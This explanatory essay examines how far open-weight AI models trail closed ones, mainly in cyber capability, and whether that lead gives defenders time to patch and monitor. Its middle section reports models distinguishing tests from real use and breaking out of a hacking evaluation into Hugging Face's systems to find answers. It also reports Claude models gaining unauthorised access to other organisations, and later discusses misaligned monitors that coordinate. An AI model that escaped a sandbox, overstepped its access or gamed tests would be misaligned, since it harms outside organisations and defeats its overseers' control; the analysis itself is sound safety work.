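General indices are a poor guide to T, since T depends on particular dangerous skills. AISI has measured the lag directly for computer attacks. It gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, so it was four months behind. AISI also tested models in simulated networks. One of these requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

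AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the result from the networks because it has few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models in cyber capability, although CAISI considered it probably the best open model when it was released.

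In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for computer security. The best open model, by then GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that the trend AISI saw has reversed, because in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. After a jump like that, the lag grows by a day every day until an open model makes a similar jump.

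The lowest recent figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. An open model is closest to the frontier on the day it arrives, so gaps measured on release days are smaller than averages over the whole period. American open models were further behind. The best, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

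The choice of test matters at least as much. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, tracks open models on another Artificial Analysis index, and two of them are the ones AISI examined:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated company network (AISI) | at least 7 months | just under 7 months |

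DeepSeek's model looks like the closer of the two to the closed models on the general index, but the further behind on both kinds of cyber test. Estimates differed even more for earlier models. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* compares models on the tests that were current in each period, and by that measure Llama 3.1 405B had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The same comparison scores Llama 2 at 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 76, although Marks thought Llama 2 was only a little worse than GPT-3.5.

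The cyber results are the most relevant of these to the threshold argument, and the private tests deserve more weight than the public ones. Open models seem to have been four to ten months behind closed ones in 2026. The gap could be as short as three months when a strong new open model is released, but that estimate rests on general indices, which probably overstate open models' capabilities.

### Why a past lag can't date the next one

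OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which was 130 days (4.3 months) later. On several tests, R1 exceeded scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach.

That number can be read in two ways. Looking back from January 2025, the best open model was as good as the best closed model of 4.3 months earlier. Looking forward from September 2024, the best closed model at the time stayed ahead of every open model for 4.3 months. Nearly all the published figures are backward-looking, which is why the LessWrong team assigns each interval to the date of the open release. Defenders would rather have today's forward-looking figure, which is how long they have until anyone can download something like the current best closed model, but nobody can know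 it until an open model has caught up.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, before R1 came out. If the 4.3-month lag had held for o1, an open model would have matched it in late April 2025. On Epoch's later scores, DeepSeek's updated R1, released at the end of May, scored just below o1, and a Qwen3 model released in late July scored above it. The wait was therefore over five months or over seven, depending on whether a score just below o1 counts as a match.

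Even the 4.3-month average holds only for some tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* examines WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks on which R1 never really caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up. An average of completed lags leaves out cases like this, where the lag hasn't ended, and these tend to be the long ones. The average is therefore a bad forecast of how long the current lead will last.

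Extrapolating from trends in the lag isn't much safer. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would draw level on that date, but on that day Raschka found the best of them 93 days behind. AISI found that open models took four months to match the closed models of February 2026 on its separate tasks, but cautions that this does not predict whether future open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

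### What the public figures leave out

All these comparisons treat an open model as available to everyone once its weights are online. But the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score. A lone attacker with one machine is therefore further behind than the headline lag suggests, although a group with money can rent the hardware.

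The lower price of open models helps attackers. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with, and one run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. An attacker who can afford one attempt with the closed model could make about 70 with the open one. If repeated attempts help, the open model's lag is shorter when both models get the same budget in dollars than when both get the same amount of text.

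The biggest omission from estimates of the lag is the models that closed developers have not released. Epoch and Raschka both warn that their figures may be too low for this reason. A developer has a model for some time before its customers do, and the true lag includes that time. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag counted from the release leaves out nearly four months. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies in April 2026, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected security customers. Open developers have unpublished models too, but those don't shorten the lag because nobody else can download them yet. If the leading closed developer is three months ahead of its own public products, an open model that appears to be four months behind is actually seven months behind.

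## How a lead in closed models becomes protection

A lag of four to ten months gives people time to prepare, but it protects them only if someone uses the closed model for defence. Defending against cyberattacks takes several steps, all of which have to fit into those months. Somebody first has to notice what the model can do and warn the people at risk. Defenders then need access to the model, or at least to tools built with it, so they can find weaknesses in their own systems. Someone has to write fixes, and the fixes have to reach the machines that need them. Someone also has to catch the attacks that still get through.

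### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the bad actors can do it. A clear forecast is enough to start it, even if no model has the capability yet. In 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving that help.

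She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end with limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability. She values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. The other way is to start the buffer earlier through better forecasting, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make a bioweapon. But a forecast can arrive before any model is good enough to use for building defences, and until then people who want to defend with AI can only prepare in other ways.

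Many of the preparations on Toner's list don't need AI. The companies that run critical infrastructure could learn what attacks to expect and get help reworking their security, and governments could plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. Her suggestions for pandemics include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to scale up vaccine production. She offers the list as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

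Toner accepts the idea that frontier models might defend against weaker ones, but only as part of the preparation. She gives two examples in a footnote: a GPT-6-level defence could stop GPT-5-level hacking, or Claude 5 could help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. A reader of her post added that "automation isn't automatic", so even a much better model can't defend anything without preparation. Toner also warns that the buffer might be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about the world's chances.

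In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less worthwhile to attempt. Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. With a cyberattack on a power grid, countries could agree to track and prosecute attackers, the grid's operator could patch its software, and hospitals could install backup power. Counting all three widens the choice of preparations a good deal, because a city that can restart its grid quickly is safer even if its software is no better.

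Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. They call a society resilient if it is good at repeating this cycle. Carrying out the response is often the hard part. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for such delays: the people who have to act don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the money or skills, or countries fail to coordinate. A six-month lead allows little time for any of these delays.

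### Noticing the capability and getting access to it

Developers have to test a model to learn what it can do, and the tests are getting less reliable. As Tse and colleagues point out, frontier models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype when the models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own earlier tests. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. The earliest was from April, and apparently nobody at Anthropic had recognised it for about three months.

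Once a developer knows, it has to decide whom to tell. Marks notes in *Thoughts on open source AI* that computer security researchers usually disclose weaknesses, while biosecurity researchers avoid discussing them openly, partly because biological weaknesses are hard to patch. The biologist Kevin Esvelt didn't tell even his adviser about his idea for gene drives, a way of spreading a gene through a wild population, until he was sure it favoured defenders. Such secrecy can be wise, but it limits how many people can work on a defence.

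Access was slow even for organisations whose job is defence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had no access, although some other government agencies did. CISA got it around 10 June, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*. If open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, CISA's wait of about two months used up between a quarter and half of the lead. Defense One (2026) also reported that federal technology leaders had complained privately that the White House's cyber office hadn't briefed them properly on using the model to scan for weaknesses.

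Other countries waited longer. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access to Mythos because European banks couldn't otherwise test their systems realistically, The Next Web reported. As part of its response, the European Commission planned to develop a blueprint for defenders' access to such models by the fourth quarter of the year, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*.

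Developers have good reason to restrict access, because every extra customer is another chance for an attacker to get in. But ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that a developer drawing up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can't predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it investigated the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading closed models, which blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

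So the closed models' lead didn't help this defender when it needed help, but an open model did. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on closed ones. It recommends that organisations choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. The episode also complicates the case for a ban, because a rule that keeps open models from attackers may also keep them from defenders whom the closed developers haven't yet approved.

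### From a weakness to a working fix

Finding weaknesses is the step AI has sped up most. Defenders start with an advantage because they can inspect their own systems and source code. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software unexpected input. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and anybody can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind caused disruption. For a while, for example, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

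Someone still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and decide which to fix first. *Beyond Model Restrictions* warns that giving models to defenders who lack the capacity for this work produces "noise without signal". According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of reports have forced some bug-report programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

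In *Beyond Glasswing*, a June article for Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that a head start is wasted unless somebody does this sorting, which they call triage. One approach they suggest is to start with companies that have many customers, such as cloud providers, because a better tool there protects thousands of organisations at once. The other is to start where a failure would do the most damage, such as energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider how long repairs take. A power grid with good fail-safes might be running again in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

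A bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. So developers have to test their patches, and the people who run the affected systems have to test them again. By late May 2026, the maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and several had asked it to slow down its disclosures.

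Faster discovery can lengthen the wait for a fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60. After six months it has a backlog of 240, and a new report waits four months if the project takes them in order. A model that is better at finding flaws makes the queue longer. The project needs more people, help with writing and testing patches, or a good way to deal with the worst flaws first.

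### Getting the fix to everyone who needs it

A patch protects only the machines that install it. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which organisations ought to fix first. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fully patch one had risen from 32 to 43 days. Verizon collected this data before the surge in AI-assisted hacking.

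Many flaws stay open much longer than the average. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, looked at individual cases of these flaws on organisations' systems. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix soon. Defenders closed more cases than ever, but the total had grown almost eightfold in four years. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up by hand and that machines must do more of the patching. His employer, Qualys, sells products for this, but judging by these numbers, working a little harder probably won't be enough.

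Attackers are much quicker. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that in 2025 they began exploiting a flaw on average seven days before a patch existed. If a closed model helps defenders find such flaws first, it could prevent many of these attacks. But announcing a patch also shows attackers where to look, and they can usually exploit the flaw before slow organisations install the patch.

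The slow ones include hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which Ee and Kraprayoon call trailing-edge organisations. These organisations have old equipment, can't easily switch it off for updates, and compete with banks for security staff. They coped partly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attackers could change that. Ee and Kraprayoon don't think access to a model will help such organisations much by itself, so they also call for translation and distribution. Translation means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular setting, such as a hospital, after testing it on a simulated copy of the hospital's systems. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. Distribution means getting the tools into use, for instance by sending engineers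 to work alongside the staff.

The warning about a wasted buffer comes from China's experience with Covid-19. After the first lockdowns, the country kept infections very low for two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when its zero-Covid policy ended. Defenders against AI may be in a worse position than China was, because they don't choose when the buffer ends. Any developer with a good enough model can end it by publishing the weights.

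Resilience work also gets neglected for political reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company almost alone. Restriction is therefore easier to carry out, even where it achieves less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

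### Catching the attacks that remain

Organisations also have to notice intruders, because none will fix everything in time. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Some intruders hide in routers and similar devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. One piece of malware went unnoticed for nearly 400 days at some organisations. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the malware, they had no record of how the intruder got in.

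These delays matter more when attackers move fast. In 2022, criminals who had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median handover took 22 seconds. If a defender doesn't read the first alert until the next morning, most of the time for a useful response has already passed.

AI can shorten this step a lot. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the July break-in, and the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Still, the models had been inside for about two and a half days, over a weekend, and had reached internal data and credentials. Afterwards, without needing a stronger model, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

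### Whether people can trust the leading model

Marks assumes that GPT-SoTA is well-behaved, but he acknowledges that subtly misaligned systems might be bad monitors of other AI systems for reasons that are hard to foresee, for example because the systems coordinate with each other.

Some of the steps require less trust in the model than others. If a model reports a flaw, an engineer can check by trying the attack. A patch is harder to check, since it might fix one flaw and introduce another. Monitoring is the hardest, because a model that ignores an attack produces nothing to check. Marks's account of safety depends heavily on monitoring. Monitoring would also give a misaligned model wide access to the systems it was meant to protect.

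In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that the danger of an AI takeover gives little reason to single out open models. If the closed models are aligned, they provide the half-year of warning, and he expects the balance between attack and defence to favour them even after that. If they aren't aligned, the big companies never had control of their own models, and hobbyists using open weights won't be the ones who cause the disaster.

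The first half is plausible for takeover, since aligned closed models would presumably be more capable than the rogue system they had to stop. But a warning is only the first step. In 2026 it took two months to get a new model to CISA, and an aligned AI can't make a hospital install a patch. A sufficiently capable AI might do most of the work itself if people let it control their systems, but that would require much more trust than asking it for advice. Alignment also doesn't guarantee that a defender gets help. The closed models that refused to help Hugging Face were following their developers' rules.

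The July break-in offers some support for the second half. The models responsible were closed, and one was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. If the most dangerous misaligned systems are inside the big companies, banning the weaker open ones does not address the larger problem.

But Alexander treats control as something companies either have or lack, when they can also have partial control. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. Nobody could have done that to a model whose weights were public. The world might cope with closed models that occasionally misbehave, because their developers can correct them, but not with open models that misbehave just as often. The episode is weak evidence about takeover, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test and the models were trying to get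 test answers, not power. It is better evidence that being able to switch off a model is useful even when the model is poorly aligned.

If a closed model is untrustworthy, people can't rely on it to defend against open models, which makes open models more dangerous. The second half of the argument is therefore a good reason to worry more about closed models without worrying less about open ones. Neither half addresses the risk of people misusing an obedient open model.

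### Harms that are easier to cause than to prevent

One commenter argued that a few harms that are easier to cause than to prevent would defeat Marks's plan, and gave the example of a bot that people fall in love with. The commenter suspected that building one is much easier than building a technology that stops people from falling in love with bots, but allowed that some cases might go the other way. For example, by the time an AI can reliably break into software, it may also be able to rewrite that software with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

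The objection matters only for catastrophic harms, because only those set the danger threshold. The love bot might make many people unhappy, but it wouldn't destroy civilisation. A harm that is easier to cause than to prevent can also still be preventable. A lead is meant to give defenders better tools than attackers have, which may make up for the attackers' easier task. Defenders also tend to have more computing power, more people and legitimate access to their own systems, though *Beyond Model Restrictions* cautions that these advantages don't automatically provide protection. Where defenders can't prevent the first harm, they may still be able to make an attack harder to attempt or limit its consequences.

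That leaves catastrophic harms that defenders can neither prevent, even with much better tools, nor contain afterwards. Marks's own rule forbids releasing a model that enables such a harm, so the objection is most serious if evaluators miss one or a developer ignores the rule. In either case, one such harm is enough for a catastrophe, however well people have prepared for all the others. Supporters of a ban still have to name a plausible example, and supporters of release have to explain how defenders would deal with it.

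### Defence delay and required advantage

Two quantities determine how much protection a lead provides. The first is the defence delay (d), the time from a closed model first reaching a dangerous capability to defences built with it being in place. It starts when the developer has the model, which may be months before anyone else does, and ends when enough of the exposed systems are protected to prevent a catastrophe. How many is enough depends on the attack. It might be most people's phones and bank accounts for mass fraud, or a few hundred control systems for an attack on the grid.

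The steps can overlap, so the total delay can be shorter than their sum. Defenders can install the first patches while the model looks for more flaws. The delay also depends on the system. A cloud company can protect all its customers with one update, but a flaw in a chip can last for decades because the affected hardware stays in use that long. Some of the most useful preparations for shortening the delay happen before the model exists. A hospital that already has the staff and procedures to install updates quickly will benefit from a new tool much sooner than one that has to hire staff first.

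The required advantage (k) is how many times more capable the defenders' tools must be than the attackers' for the defence to hold. If equally good tools are enough, k is 1. It can be lower where defenders have other advantages, such as knowing their own network. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in and reconstructed it with a weaker model than those used in the attack, although it lost some data first.

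Cost can raise k. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026) recounts an argument by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that defenders may not be able to afford the best models for everything they have to protect, while attackers need to pay only for the part they choose to attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and a thorough check costs $100 each. Checking them all costs the company $100,000, but an attacker can try ten for $1,000. If the company settles for a cheaper model than the best one available, its real advantage is smaller than the gap between the best closed and open models.

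The delay also reduces the advantage. Defences already in place when an open model arrives come from an earlier closed model. If the open model is six months behind and the defence delay is four months, defenders' tools come from a closed model only two months ahead of the open one. If the delay is eight months, their tools come from a weaker model than the one attackers can now download.

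## What different rates of progress do to the comparison

If the defenders' tools come from a model four months newer than the one attackers have matched, the defenders have a big advantage when models are improving quickly and hardly any when they aren't. The formula below quantifies this advantage, but it is this reference's own illustration and simplifies a great deal.

Suppose the capability of the best closed model doubles every D months. Open models trail by the lag L, so today's best open model is as capable as the best closed model was L months ago. Defenders built the defences now in place with the best closed model of d months ago, where d is the defence delay. The two models are L − d months of progress apart, so the defenders' advantage is

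2^((L − d)/D)

Defence holds if this number is at least k, the required advantage. With a lag of six months, which is within the range that testers found in 2026, the advantage works out as follows:

| Defence delay | Capability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 9 months | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Faster progress widens the capability gap between attackers and defenders, whichever side is ahead. With a delay of two months, the defenders' tools are more than twice as capable as the attackers' under fast progress, but only 26% better under slow progress. With a delay of nine months, the attackers have the better model at every rate of progress. The defenders then have 84% of the attackers' capability under slow progress and little more than half under fast progress.

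Solving for the lag gives the lead that defenders need:

L ≥ d + D × log₂ k

If equally good tools are enough, k is 1 and the last term disappears. Defenders then only have to finish before the open model arrives, however fast models are improving. But if they need tools 1.5 times as capable as the attackers' and their delay is two months, they need a lag of about four months when capability doubles every 3.6 months, and about nine when it doubles every 12. A six-month lag is too short in the slower case because models improve too little in that time.

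Defenders who can manage with worse tools have the opposite problem, because they need a longer lag when progress is faster. If k is 0.75 and the delay is nine months, a six-month lag is enough at the slowest rate in the table but not at the two faster rates.

A shorter delay is also worth more when progress is faster. Each month saved improves defenders' position by about 21% at the fastest rate and 6% at the slowest. A government that expects rapid progress therefore has more reason to pay for quick patching.

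### What a doubling measures

The two faster rates in the table come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR co-authors introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. They measured length by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

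*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the length of tasks AI models could handle was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models could then handle tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers were easy to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had already found progress of about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but progress had not slowed by November.

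A model that can work on tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to a defender, or twice as dangerous. Putting 3.6 months into the formula assumes that hacking, patching and monitoring all improve at the same rate as the time horizon, and they probably don't. Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

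AI agents' performance on research inside AI companies is just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Their time horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore probably only a few hours.

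The writer Ramez Naam emphasises this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had extrapolated. If he is right, D is longer than 3.6 months for messy work. Much defensive work is messy, such as deciding which of 500 reported flaws to fix first. Much offensive work is too, but an attacker can at least check whether a break-in succeeded.

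Suppose, with invented numbers, that models' ability to find flaws doubles every four months and their ability to fix them doubles every twelve. After a year, they are eight times as good at finding flaws and twice as good at fixing them. Open and closed models both improve at these rates, so the lag between them hasn't changed, but k in the formula has risen and defenders need a bigger lead than they did a year earlier.

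METR's chart did not show the gap between open and closed models in mid-2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems and found time horizons for 26 of them, all closed. The six-month lag comes from other tests, so the ratios in the table combine two kinds of measurement.

Comparing L with d is more reliable than comparing the ratios because it doesn't depend on any scale of capability. How much better the defenders' tools are, and whether that's enough, depends on the skill.

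### When extra computing power buys less

Marks thought closed systems far above T would probably exist by the time somebody released a model above T. A commenter on his post agreed that this was likely but considered it far from guaranteed. The commenter argued that scaling up a model works, but each further gain costs more than the last. A developer would have to keep increasing its spending steeply to maintain a constant lead. Even the richest projects would reach a limit somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion, and open models would then catch up unless something else intervened.

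If capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, say one point. A leader with 1,000 units of computing power then scores 3, and a follower with 100 scores 2. If the follower gets 316 units, it scores 2.5. The leader still has 3.2 times as much computing power, but the gap in capability has halved. To restore its one-point lead, the leader needs 3,160 units, which is over 2,800 more than the follower has. The same lead originally required 900 more.

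These diminishing returns don't close the gap by themselves. If both developers increase their computing power tenfold every year, the leader stays one point ahead. If the leader manages tenfold and the follower only threefold, the gap grows by about half a point a year. The commenter's argument also depends on the leader running short of money or chips before the follower does. Pilz and colleagues expect that to happen eventually, though not in the near future, because no company can increase its spending exponentially for long.

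A stronger version of the argument doesn't need the leader to run out of anything. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones even if the leaders scale up exponentially faster. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. The avoidable part of the loss follows a power law,

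loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is effective computing power, including the benefit of better methods and chips, and A and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. As C grows, the loss approaches zero. The leader gets close to zero first, and after that it has almost nothing left to gain while the follower is still improving.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same three researchers and two colleagues (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) later showed how much this depends on using loss as the measure. They prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, the gap eventually disappears. If a measure has no maximum, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. On a measure that grows with the logarithm of computing power, for example, a leader whose computing power grows faster stays ahead for good.

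Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, so after a while a cheap model suits this engineer nearly as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and the biggest models keep getting better at that.

Results from even one test can suggest both that open models are catching up and that they aren't. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power in training. Suppose a closed model has 90 times as much as an open one, and the closed model gets 10% of questions wrong while the open one gets 20% wrong. Much later, both have improved, and their error rates are 1% and 2%. The difference in scores has shrunk from ten percentage points to one,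 which suggests that the open model has nearly caught up, but it still makes twice as many errors as the closed one.

Defence may depend on the models' remaining errors. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. The defenders' closed model finds 990 of them and the attackers' open model finds 980. If the open model misses everything the closed one misses, the attackers find only flaws that the defenders have already fixed. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the attackers probably find nine or ten of the ten flaws the defenders missed. The small difference in scores doesn't show which of these will happen.

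Pilz and colleagues point out that even a slight advantage can be worth a lot in a direct contest, as when share traders have slightly faster computers than their rivals. They also note that after a model stops improving, leading companies can still run more copies of it, or faster copies. Both points help defenders under diminishing returns, but neither helps much against an attack that has no good defence.

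Diminishing returns favour supporters of a ban where defence needs much better tools, because those tools may never exist. Where equally good tools are enough, diminishing returns favour the timing reply, because slower progress gives people more time to prepare before T arrives. Evidence of diminishing returns would be a closed developer greatly increasing its computing power but gaining little on difficult private tests, while open developers get closer to it on the same tests.

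That hadn't happened by early 2026. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the lag was holding steady at about six months. He was surprised it wasn't growing, since the top three American companies had vastly more resources, and he suggested the logarithmic relationship as a possible reason. But when capability doubled every seven months, a six-month lag put the best closed model 1.8 times ahead of the best open one, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag puts it 3.2 times ahead. If the general lag applies to time horizons, the gap has grown since 2023, contrary to what the commenter expected.

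### When AI speeds up AI research

The commenter had allowed for one big exception. If AI began to accelerate AI research, the leaders might get compounding returns and increase their lead. In 2023 the commenter put the chance of this happening within five years at more than 30%.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the only cause. It attributed most of the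 current speed-up to AI, about 80% according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the remaining scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, progress is by his estimate only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main part.

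The staff interviews also suggest a speed-up, but they don't show how large it is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's progress had only doubled. Either the employees overestimated their productivity or some other part of the work was holding them back, and quite possibly both.

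If capability doubled every 1.8 months and nothing else changed, the defenders' advantage would rise from 2.2 to 4.7 with a two-month delay and fall from 0.56 to 0.31 with a nine-month delay. But the lag would probably change as well. Suppose closed developers double their speed while open developers, who start six months behind, continue at the old one. The open developers now need two years to do what the closed ones do in one. When the closed developers finish a model at the end of the first year, the open developers take another 18 months to match it, instead of six.

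Daniel Kokotajlo's army of superintelligences would come from this kind of acceleration. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* criticises forecasts like his for leaving out open models. In a discussion under the post, Kokotajlo writes that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion "that it means irrelevance". The post's author asks how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 when an equally capable one, freely available in 2028, isn't worth mentioning. Kokotajlo relies on the army in his answer, which amounts to assuming that d is very short. That's plausible for defences that AI can build and run by itself, but not for a hospital that needs a year to replace its equipment. Faster research makes that hospital's position worse.

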